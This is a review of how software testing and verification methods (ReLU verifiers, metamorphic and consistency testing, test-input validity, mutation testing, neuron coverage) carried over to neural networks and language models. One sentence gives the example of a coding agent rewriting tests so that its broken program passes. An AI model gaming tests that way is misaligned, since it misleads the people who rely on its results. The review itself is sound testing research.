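# Software Testing and Verification Methods in Machine Learning Safety: What Carried Over

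## Background: testing, proof and trained networks

Software testing and formal verification are the two established ways of checking that a computer program does what its makers intend. A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and examines the outputs. In formal verification, someone writes the intended behaviour as a mathematical statement and tries to prove that the program satisfies it on every input. Both methods were developed for code written by people, whereas neural networks get their behaviour from training on data. From about 2017, researchers in both fields began applying their methods to neural networks, hoping to make them dependable enough for cars, aircraft and hospitals, but only some of the methods became established there.

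### Testing and proof

SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in a standard guide to the software profession, defines testing as checking a program's behaviour on a finite set of cases, selected from a range of possible executions that is usually infinite. Even a finite range is rarely small. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, so the tester has to choose some, such as ordinary values, values at the edge of the permitted range, and values that broke an earlier version. For each one the tester needs a *test oracle*, which is any means of deciding whether the output is right. Testers judge how thorough the set is by measuring code coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches (the two ways out of every "if") that at least one test has run.

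Coverage helps testers find bugs that only rare inputs trigger. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that goes wrong only when its input is the hexadecimal number deadbeef. Random 32-bit inputs hit that value about once in 4.3 billion tries. But a coverage report shows the branch that no test has entered, and the tester can then work out which input leads there.

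In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show that bugs are present, never that they are absent. *Dijkstra's Aircraft* (Brucker, 2016) describes how advocates of verification still cite the remark in their long-running dispute with advocates of testing. The remark is a slight exaggeration, because if a function has few enough possible inputs, one can test them all. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, points out that Dijkstra discussed such exceptions in the same text.

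Program proof goes back at least to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials always stops and always gives the right answer. He proved a fact about each instruction, then combined these facts into a proof about the whole program. According to Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, people still write proofs in very much the same way. The statement to be proved now has a precondition, which specifies the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which specifies what must be true of the result. In one of Albarghouthi's toy examples, the program adds 1 to any $x \le 0.1$, and the postcondition requires a result of at most 1. The claim is false because the input 0.1, called a *counterexample*, gives 1.1. If the limit is raised to 1.1, one line of algebra proves the claim for infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could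 do.

Proof takes a lot of work. Someone has to write the statement to be proved (the *specification*), the proof covers only that statement, and the effort grows quickly with the size of the program. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) write in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, that verification scales poorly, while testing may scale but is incomplete. Safety engineers accept the extra work where lives are at stake. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, note that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, highly recommends formal methods at its stricter levels. The version they examined did not recommend AI techniques, so engineers who wanted to use a neural network in the controller had no recognised way to check it.

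### What a ReLU network computes

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a table of weights $W$, adds a list of biases $b$, and passes every resulting number through an activation function. Verification research has mostly dealt with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

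$$z = Wx + b, \qquad a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Each entry of $a$ is the output of one neuron, and $a$ becomes the input of the next layer. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. The full stack of layers computes a function $f$. A classifier has one output per class, and its answer is the class with the largest output, $\arg\max_i f_i(x)$. During training, an optimisation program repeatedly makes small changes to $W$ and $b$ to bring the outputs closer to the correct answers in the training data.

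Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, prints two tiny networks side by side, each with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The first computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2),$$

which is exactly the larger of the two inputs. The last two terms always add up to $x_2$, and the first term adds the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds it, if it does. The second network has the same shape but weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03, the sort of numbers that training leaves behind. It outputs 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this one computes. It looks like a slightly sloppy maximum. But put (−5, −3) through the same weights and all three ReLU neurons output zero. Only the final bias is left, so the network answers 0.07 where the maximum is −3.

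Suppose the answer had to stay within 1 of the true maximum. No test with both inputs between 0 and 10 would have caught the failure, because the error there never reaches 1. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that such requirements hold. *Learning to Split* (2025), a paper on verifiers, describes the usual form of the problem, in which the verifier is given a set $X$ of inputs and a condition $\phi$ that describes bad outputs, and must determine whether any $x$ in $X$ makes $\phi(f(x))$ true. Any such $x$ is a counterexample, and if there are none, the network is safe with respect to $\phi$ on all of $X$.

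The question can be answered because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. On any given input, each neuron is either on (it passes $z$ through) or off (it outputs zero). For a fixed on/off pattern, the whole network is one linear formula, which is easy to analyse. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which can be as high as $2^N$ for a network with $N$ ReLU neurons. That is 8 for Bollig's networks and more than a million once $N$ reaches 20.

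### Why the old methods do not fit as they stand

Nobody wrote down the second network's behaviour. In *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, the report of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) call this a new programming paradigm, in which developers let a program be "learned" from large datasets instead of specifying it in code. Developers influence the result only indirectly, through the training data, the features and the architecture, so when the network misbehaves there may be no line of code to correct. Zhang and colleagues point out that the fault can lie in the data, the training code or the underlying library.

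Code coverage also stops being informative. For most of the networks they tested, Pei and colleagues found that a single random input ran 100% of the code while activating less than 10% of the neurons. A network's code is mostly matrix multiplication, and every input goes through all of it. Albarghouthi describes networks as data-flow graphs, which specify what input each computation needs, whereas the control-flow graphs of ordinary programs specify the order in which operations run. Every ReLU is in a sense a branch, since it acts as a small "if", but nobody chose it to mean anything, so a tester who finds one unexercised can't tell from the code what behaviour it controls.

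Then there is the specification. Turing could compare a program with the mathematical definition of the factorial. There is no such definition of a cat in a photograph, and Bollig observes that if one could write it down, one probably would not need the network. Researchers therefore fall back on partial properties. The best-studied is *local robustness*, which requires the answer to stay the same for every input $x'$ within some distance $\delta$ of a given input $x$:

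$$\|x - x'\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max_i f_i(x') = \arg\max_i f_i(x).$$

A network can satisfy this and still be wrong about $x$, in which case it is wrong about all the neighbours too.

Devanbu and colleagues add two more obstacles, randomness and sparseness. Fuzzing, which runs a program on random inputs, assumes that the program has a defined job to do on most of them, but most combinations of pixels are noise. Training is random, but once the weights are fixed, a network of this kind always gives the same output for the same input. Zhang and Li cite this as the reason that a network can be verified without running it. In some respects networks are easier to analyse than ordinary code. They have no loops of unpredictable length, and they are differentiable almost everywhere, so a tester can compute which small change to an input will push the output towards a mistake. The missing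 specification seems the hardest obstacle to overcome, because better tools don't obviously help with it.

### The communities and what they count as evidence

Software testing researchers publish mainly at software engineering conferences such as ICSE, FSE, ISSTA and ASE. A typical paper there presents a tool, runs it on several existing systems and reports how many faults it found. Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues (2021), in *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems*, classified 156 empirical studies on engineering AI systems and found that 37.8% were case studies and 22.4% were benchmarks, which compare algorithms in a standard setting. They suggest that benchmarks are common because the field is data-driven.

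Researchers in formal methods publish mainly at CAV and TACAS. They expect a mathematical argument that the algorithm is right, followed by a table of how many problems it settled within a time limit. The main machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the standard evidence there is a score on data that the developers held back from training. For $m$ held-out inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, and a model whose prediction is $h(x_i)$, the score is

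$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{I}\big(h(x_i) = y_i\big),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Machine learning researchers call this testing as well, which causes some confusion. They are estimating an average over inputs like those already collected. A software tester goes looking for the failures, including ones so rare that they would barely move the average.

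Of the papers Zhang and colleagues gathered, 38.2% appeared at software engineering venues and only 19.4% at AI venues. The gap surprised them, but it may be partly explained by their search for words like "test" and "bug". A machine learning researcher doing similar work might well write about "adversarial examples", inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong.

Most of this work belongs to machine learning safety in the sense of reliability and robustness, which aims to keep a system doing its given task when inputs are rare, noisy or hostile. Alignment research aims instead to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their developers intend. A recogniser that misreads a stop sign because of a sticker has failed at robustness, while a coding agent that rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes has an alignment problem, and it may do this very reliably.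 Early on, at least some formal methods researchers deliberately kept the two apart. In *Formal methods and software engineering for DL*, Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky (2019) looked at eight safety properties that Taylor and colleagues had proposed for advanced machine learning, and judged most of them "premature" until deep learning engineering had matured. The exception was the ability to detect inputs for which the training data do not determine the right answer.

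### From 2007 to language models

The first papers were few and scattered. Hains and colleagues count roughly two papers a year on the safety of neural networks from 2003 to 2014. Murphy and colleagues wrote about testing machine learning programs in 2007 and 2008, as did Xie and colleagues in 2009. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella published a method for verifying neural networks, which they tried on a network of about 20 neurons. Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to adversarial examples in a paper first posted in 2013, and a 2015 statement of research priorities for beneficial AI included verification.

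Research on testing and verifying neural networks surged in 2017 and 2018. The verifier Reluplex and the testing tool DeepXplore appeared in 2017, and DeepTest, DeepGauge, TensorFuzz and the verifier AI² followed within about a year. The best measure of the growth is a collection of 248 studies on software engineering for AI by Martínez-Fernández and colleagues. It contains 4 studies from 2015 and 102 from 2019, which is slightly more than a doubling every year and well above the growth of computer science publishing as a whole. The collection also covers requirements, design and maintenance, so it tracks testing only loosely, though testing and quality were among the most studied topics. Other counts mostly agree. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, by Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), reviewed 202 papers, most of them very recent. The exception is a list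 compiled by Hains and colleagues, which has 3, 7, 16 and 9 papers for the years 2015 to 2018. The list has only 35 papers, so the drop in 2018 probably reflects the sample more than the field.

CheckList brought behavioural testing to language processing in 2020, and VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, began the same year. Large language models then changed what many testers worked on. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a research roadmap, lists 14 papers from 2023 and 84 from 2024, nearly all about using language models to test software. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies in which a language model helps decide whether an output is right, found 54 aimed at general-purpose software and two at machine learning systems. Both reviews cover models used as tools, so they would miss a paper that tests a model by other means. Still, they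 show how much effort now goes into using models to test software, the reverse of the direction in 2017. Work on verification has also continued, and Bollig's lecture notes now include transformers, the architecture behind language models.

### What counts as carried over

A burst of papers is weak evidence that a method works. From here on, a method has *carried over* only if it meets three conditions:

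1. People still use it or improve it in 2025–26.
2. People outside the community that brought it use it too.
3. Its central claim has survived tests by researchers who had no part in proposing it.

Continued use alone is weak evidence that a method carried over, because a research community can keep a method going for years by citing itself. Adoption elsewhere is better evidence, but outsiders also pick up tools because they are convenient or because a reviewer asked for them. This report therefore also requires independent tests of the method's central claim. For a measure of how thorough a set of tests is, the claim is that sets with higher scores reveal more faults, and for a verifier, it is that whatever it reports as proved is true. A method that fails any one of these conditions does not count as having carried over.

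## What counts as a failure: oracles, valid inputs and faults

A tester can run a network on a million inputs in an afternoon, but finding failures requires a way to tell which outputs are wrong. For a trained network, it is often unclear what the right output was, whether the input was a valid test, and whether a single mistake counts as a fault when some mistakes are expected.

### The oracle problem and ways round it

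*A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines the *oracle problem* as the situation in which checking a test's result is extremely difficult or impossible. People can act as the oracle for pictures of cats, though this costs money. The problem is worse for language models. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that their outputs are open-ended and can change from run to run, and that one input can have several acceptable answers, so human labellers may disagree about which outputs are correct. Developers who build on a ready-made model also tend to have no labelled data for testing, since they needed none for training.

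Software testers had ways to check programs without knowing the correct output long before anyone tested neural networks. In *differential testing*, the tester gives the same input to several programs that should do the same job and looks for disagreements. Pei and colleagues used this idea in DeepXplore, which compares networks trained for the same task. A disagreement proves that at least one network is wrong, but not which one. If the networks all learned the same mistake from the same data, they will agree and the test will miss it.

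*Property-based testing* needs only one program. The tester writes a condition that every output must meet, and a tool generates random inputs to find one whose output violates it. The output of a sorting program, for instance, must be in order and contain the same items as the input. Useful conditions are hard to find for a cat recogniser. Requiring the output to be one of the permitted labels, for example, would not catch a photo of a cat labelled as a dog.

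*Metamorphic testing*, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, uses conditions that link two or more runs. Few people know the sine of 1.3, but it has to equal the sine of π − 1.3, and a program that gives two different values has a bug. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the traditional definition. A metamorphic relation for a program $f$ involves at least two inputs and has the form

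$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{R}_o\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)\big), \qquad n \ge 2.$$

If the inputs satisfy the relation $\mathcal{R}_i$, the outputs must satisfy the relation $\mathcal{R}_o$. The tester takes an existing input, changes it in a way that satisfies $\mathcal{R}_i$, runs the program on both versions and checks whether the outputs satisfy $\mathcal{R}_o$. The tester writes the relations once and can then use them as an oracle for as many inputs as they can generate.

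Murphy and colleagues brought metamorphic testing to machine learning in 2008. Relations can be exact when the program under test is the one that does the learning. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new item the label of the most similar training examples, so shuffling the training data or doubling every measurement should not change its answers. If the answers do change, either the code has a bug or it breaks ties by order, and the tester can find out which. According to *Prioritization of Metamorphic Relations to reduce the cost of testing* (2022), Murphy and colleagues identified six relations, and testing exposed real bugs in three machine learning tools. Testers also found faults in Weka, an open-source machine learning toolkit.

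Ten years later, researchers were applying relations to trained models. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) lists work from 2018 by Dwarakanath and colleagues on image classifiers and by Sun and Zhou on machine translation, where the tests needed no reference translation. Relations for trained models are rarely exact. For example, the mathematics of a trained network doesn't require it to give the same answer when a picture gets slightly darker. A test of that relation relies on the tester's belief that the answer should stay the same, which is a weaker basis than a mathematical requirement.

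### A driving example, and where its relation breaks

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks that had come second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. The networks take images from a car's camera and output a steering angle of up to 25 degrees to either side, divided by 25 so that it lies between −1 and 1.

A full specification of correct steering would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver, which Tian and colleagues considered infeasible. Instead they altered the images. They changed the brightness and contrast, blurred, shifted, stretched, sheared and rotated the pictures, and added artificial fog and rain. The simplest relation would require exactly the same angle before and after. But a car can safely tolerate small variations, so this would raise a great many false alarms. Tian and colleagues settled on

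$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \;\le\; \lambda \,\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}},$$

where $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the altered version of image $i$, $\hat\theta_i$ is the human-provided angle for the original, and $\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. The tester chooses $\lambda$.

For Chauffeur, the network that came third, Tian and colleagues measured an error of 0.06. With $\lambda = 1$, the output for an altered image may differ from the label by at most $\sqrt{0.06} \approx 0.245$, or about 6 degrees. Suppose the label is 5 degrees to the left. In artificial rain, an output of 9 degrees left passes, but an output of 3 degrees right is 8 degrees off and fails. With $\lambda = 4$, the tolerance doubles to 12 degrees, and the second output passes even though it turns the car the wrong way. A small $\lambda$ produces false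 alarms, a large one lets dangerous errors pass, and there is no principled way to choose the value.

The formula uses the human label from the original image and assumes that it still fits the altered one, so strictly speaking it no longer relates two outputs of the network. The method therefore needs labels, but one label serves for every altered copy of an image.

Tian and colleagues reported thousands of erroneous behaviours. The mean squared error was 0.41 for images that broke the relation and 0.035 for their originals. In angles, the typical deviation from the human label rose from about 5 degrees to 16. Part of that gap comes from how the images were selected, because an image counts as breaking the relation only if the network's answer for it is far from the label.

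The relation can also be wrong. Tian and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees, and they concede that after such a large rotation nobody can automatically define the correct output without knowing what is in the image. A road that ran straight ahead now leans to one side, so a different steering angle may be reasonable. A large sideways shift makes the car appear to have drifted in its lane, and a network that steers back, as a good driver would, fails the test. The test can also pass a network that should fail. If someone darkens the image until the lane markings vanish, the right response is to slow down or hand over control, yet a network that repeats its daylight angle passes.

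To reduce such false alarms, Tian and colleagues reported violations only for alterations that left the average error close to its original value:

$$\big|\mathrm{MSE}_{(\mathrm{trans},\,\mathrm{param})} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}\big| \le \epsilon.$$

This removes the 30-degree rotations. It would also remove fog if the network drove badly in nearly all fog, because the formula gives the same result whether the relation is bad or the network consistently fails. Someone still has to look at the pictures to decide which is the case.

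### Language models, and models that outperform their judges

Metamorphic relations reached language processing partly under another name. CheckList, published by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020, is a method for writing tests of language systems, organised by ability, such as handling negation or recognising names. Some of its tests are small cases with known answers. Others check that an irrelevant change, such as swapping one city for another in an airline review, leaves the output alone, or that a relevant change moves the output in the expected direction. For example, adding an angry sentence to the end of a review should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. These last two kinds of test use metamorphic relations, and CheckList came from language processing researchers, so the idea was useful outside the software testing community.

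The method is most attractive when nobody can supply labels because the model is better at the task than its judges. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) addresses this case and describes its approach as an instance of metamorphic testing. Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the unknown right answers to the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The tester looks for conditions $P$ and $Q$ such that whenever $P$ holds for the inputs, $Q$ must hold for the right answers. If the inputs satisfy $P$ but the model's outputs violate $Q$, at least one output is wrong, even if no human can tell which.

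Chess suits this well because its rules imply many such conditions. If White and Black swap positions and nothing else changes, the player to move has the same chances. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine far stronger than any human. It rates positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). In 400,000 positions from a game database, swapping the sides changed the rating by more than 0.25 in about 0.01% of cases, and playing a forced move changed it that much in 0.05%, or roughly 200 positions. Rotating or reflecting the board did the same in 0.6% of 200,000 artificial positions without pawns.

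Some failures were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move its estimate of Black's chance fell to zero. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela search eight times as many nodes, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. They also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm that searched for the most inconsistent evaluations, and found up to nine times as many failures.

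Fluri and colleagues next asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events, counting a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-4 missed by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of such pairs, and GPT-3.5-turbo on 52.6%. When a question was reworded, GPT-4's probabilities differed by more than 0.2 in 12.5% of cases. Randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in this test. GPT-4's highest rate of strong violations was 58.8%, on Bayes' rule, $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$. That rate isn't comparable with the others because the measure is the square root of the gap between the two sides, so any gap above 0.04 counts as strong. Both models date from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

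Fluri and colleagues also tested the same models on legal cases. GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, and in 78 cases it denied bail but granted it when the suspect's criminal record was made worse. Recognizing that something is wrong in these cases requires no legal expertise.

If developers start training models to pass consistency checks, the checks may lose their value. Fluri and colleagues tried a mild version of this by instructing GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question first and then answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposite questions but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded ones. They call this a small bit of evidence that better consistency on one check need not carry over to the others, and it rests on only about a hundred questions and one prompt. A more basic limit of these checks is that a model can be perfectly consistent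 and still wrong every time.

Cho and colleagues measured how often that happens. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks, and collected 191 relations from them. They automated 36 of these and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The models broke the relations in 18% of tests on average, but the rate ranged from almost 0% to 80% depending on the relation. The 80% rate came from tests that swapped two entities in a one-way relationship, such as a parent and a child, and checked whether the model gave the opposite relationship.

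Since the test questions came from labelled datasets, Cho and colleagues could compare the metamorphic verdicts with the known answers:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation broken | about 11% | about 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37 of every 100 tests, and the relation broke in only 10 of those 37. The metamorphic tests therefore missed nearly three quarters of the wrong answers, apparently mostly because a model that misinterprets a question also misinterprets its paraphrase. But about half of the violations occurred where the original answer was right, so checking only that answer would have missed them.

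Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 of the violations by hand and judged 62% to be real errors. Many of the false alarms came from alterations that changed the input too much. One alteration, meant to introduce a misspelling, turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Other false alarms came from the way outputs were compared. A model asked how Charles I was related to Charles II may correctly describe either their family relationship or the succession. Earlier metamorphic tests of language software had similar rates of false alarms, so language models have not made this problem worse. But when more than a third of alarms are false, a person has to check them, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

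The claim that metamorphic violations point to real errors therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. The test was not fully independent, because Terragni, one of the three, argues publicly for wider use of the method and did a doctorate under Cheung, who co-invented it. Research on the method is active, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys its applications to hallucination, fairness, dialogue and autonomous agents, as well as work in which language models propose the metamorphic relations.

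### How much developers use it

Terragni counts more than 5,450 Google Scholar entries that mention metamorphic testing and cites deployments at Meta, NASA and Google. Ordinary developers use it much less. In *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues gathered 2,018 test files from open-source projects that train their own models and used a language model to identify the main testing strategy in each. Metamorphic testing was the main strategy in 67 files (3.3%). Almost half (46.2%) were smoke tests, which check little more than whether the code runs without crashing. They found no file whose main strategy was neuron coverage.

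Yet when the same researchers surveyed 100 practitioners in August 2025, 75 said that they used metamorphic testing at least about once a month. The two figures are hard to reconcile. Each file received only one label, so the file count could miss a metamorphic check inside a longer file. When Cannavale and colleagues labelled 35 files by hand, they matched the language model on only 17, although they found its other choices defensible. But the survey is probably weaker evidence than the files, which contain checks that developers wrote down and kept. The respondents were paid participants from an online platform, and someone who had once rotated a picture to see what would happen could honestly report using metamorphic testing.

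There seems to be demand, since 77 of the 100 agreed that the lack of clear oracles is a challenge, but they complained about the cost of integrating specialised tools and how badly the tools fit their way of working. Even developers who do use metamorphic relations tend to write them by hand. The maintainers of GluonNLP, a language processing library, have a test that swaps the rows and columns of a network's input and checks that the output is the same apart from that swap. This relation is exact, much like those for nearest-neighbour classifiers, and it tests the code more than what the network has learned.

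### Valid inputs

Ordinary programs often check their inputs. A square-root function, for example, can raise an error when given −4. But a neural network accepts any grid of numbers of the right size, so an animal classifier given a photograph of a car will label it as an animal. That shouldn't count as a failure, because none of the available labels was correct.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a *valid input* as one to which a human expert can confidently assign a label from the task's own domain. A valid input doesn't have to be realistic, since a heavily edited photograph of a dog may look absurd and still obviously show a dog. Validity matters because many testing tools search for images that a network gets wrong, and such a search may well produce invalid ones. The tools also assume that an altered image keeps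 the label of the original image (the *seed*), as Tian and colleagues assumed for steering angles.

Riccio and Tonella checked both assumptions for five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations work inside a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images like those in its training data. DeepJanus converts a handwritten digit into a set of curves, bends them and redraws the digit. The tools targeted classifiers for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN) and everyday objects (ImageNet). Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for each digit task, and all but DeepJanus, which could not handle ImageNet, produced 20 for ImageNet. The study is somewhat narrow because every digit image started from a 5 and every ImageNet image from a pizza. Then 220 people recruited online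 said what they saw in the images, with two people judging each one.

Where the two judges agreed, they accepted as valid 96% of the handwritten digits on average and about 81% of the house numbers. But on average, only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed the digit they had started from. The most striking results came from Sinvad, which produced 100 house numbers that the classifier supposedly got wrong. The judges agreed on 74 of them and considered 67 valid, but only 9% of those 67 still showed a 5, which leaves about six real misclassifications out of 100. In most of the others, Sinvad had turned the 5 into a different digit, which the classifier may well have read correctly.

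Riccio and Tonella also examined whether software could replace the human judges. Both automated validators they tried use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder reconstructs images like its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests an invalid input. The validators therefore measure familiarity, which often, but not always, coincides with validity. They agreed with people 78% of the time overall, but they rejected nearly all of the DeepJanus house numbers, which were black and white and so unlike the training photographs. The human judges accepted 61% of the house numbers on which they agreed. On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image, including Sinvad images in which people saw only an incoherent patchwork.

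Better image generators might have solved the problem. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of generative model: variational autoencoders (VAEs), generative adversarial networks (GANs) and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion. Each started from up to 100 seeds per task, and a genetic algorithm altered the images until the classifier changed its answer. 364 people then judged the results. The table covers the larger of two step sizes. Each cell shows how many misclassified images the generator produced, how many of these were considered valid by both of its judges, and how many of the valid ones had kept their label.

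| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

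In total, the generators produced 1,104 apparent failures, and the judges confirmed 363 of them, about a third. The rest include images on which the two judges disagreed, so some may have been real failures. Diffusion did very well on pizzas and badly on digits, possibly because Stable Diffusion was trained on colour pictures and had to be adapted to small grey ones. Newer generators therefore help with photographs, but a tool that counts failures by comparing the classifier's answer with the seed's label will still count many that aren't real. Papers that rank testing tools by the number of failures found have the same problem. Critics of neuron coverage make a related complaint about unnatural test images.

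### When a wrong answer is a bug

Even a real misclassification may not be a bug in the usual sense. The ImageNet classifier that Maryam and colleagues tested has an accuracy of 75%, so its developers already know that it gets one picture in four wrong and learn little from one more error. There is also usually no line of code to correct. Terragni observes that a developer working with a language model can rewrite the prompt or filter the outputs, but the root cause may remain in the model's parameters.

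In a conference keynote, Tonella (2022) asked what a bug is, what a valid input is and when a test has detected a fault, and argued that the choice of definition strongly affects whether a testing technique appears to work. For example, in the house-number experiment, Sinvad found 100 failures when any departure from the seed's label counted, but about six when the image also had to be valid and keep its label.

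One solution is to reserve the word "fault" for mistakes people make when building and training a network. Humbatova and colleagues catalogued these in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2020), drawing on 1,059 items from GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. Their main categories are the model's structure, the shape and type of its data, the training process, the use of graphics processors, and calls to the deep learning library. A programmer might choose the wrong loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), forget to normalise the data, or leave out a layer. Often training still finishes without a crash but produces a worse network than it should have, and people may not notice unless they know how good the network could have been.

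DeepCrime, a tool that Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella presented in 2021, deliberately inserts such faults into training programs. It adapts *mutation testing*, in which a tester plants small defects in a program and counts how many the tests detect. Tests that miss most of the planted defects would presumably miss real ones too. Humbatova and colleagues derived 35 kinds of defect from studies of real faults and implemented 24. They include corrupting some of the training labels and changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update.

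For ordinary code, a test detects a planted defect if it passes on the original program and fails on the altered one. This doesn't work for neural networks because training is random, and two runs of the same correct program produce networks that fail on different inputs. DeepCrime trains the original and the altered program several times each and measures the accuracy of every resulting network on the same test data. It counts the defect as detected only if the difference between the two groups of scores is statistically significant and reasonably large. This suits a system with an expected error rate much better than counting single mistakes does. It also takes a lot of computation, since each planted defect requires a series of training runs, which would be infeasible for a large language model.

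The difficulties mostly disappear in the libraries that nearly all networks run on, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. A library is code written by people, with defined functions. Matrix multiplication, for example, has one right answer, up to rounding. A crash is a bug, and so is a function that returns clearly different results on a CPU and a GPU, which makes differential testing easy to apply. Testers still need valid inputs, which here are short programs that call the library correctly, but they can check whether a program works by running it.

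*A Roadmap for Software Testing in Open-Collaborative and AI-Powered Era* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of producing such programs. FreeFuzz, by Wei and colleagues, collects code from library documentation, developers' tests and published models, then varies it. It found 49 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, 38 of which the developers confirmed as new. TitanFuzz, by Deng and colleagues, uses one language model to write programs that call a chosen library function and a second to rewrite parts of them. It found 65 bugs in the same libraries. These counts don't depend on anyone's opinion of what a picture shows, and fixing the faulty code benefits every network that runs on the new version.

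## How much has been tested: neuron coverage and its critics

A tester who can recognise failures still has to decide when to stop testing. If a network passes 1,000 tests, it may be dependable, or the tests may all have exercised the same small part of it. For ordinary programs, testers check this with a *coverage criterion*, a rule that lists what the tests must exercise. The list contains every statement for statement coverage, every branch for branch coverage, and every path through the program for path coverage. The score is the share of the list that at least one test has exercised. Path coverage is the most demanding of the three because a program with 20 "ifs" in a row can have more than a million paths.

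Researchers disagree about how well coverage scores predict whether tests will find bugs. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) treats the link as largely proved by experiment. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes that found little correlation. Either way, a coverage report helps developers find untested code.

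### Counting neurons

Since almost any input runs all of a network's code, Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with neurons $N$,

$$\mathrm{NC}(T, t) = \frac{\big|\{\,n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t\,\}\big|}{|N|}.$$

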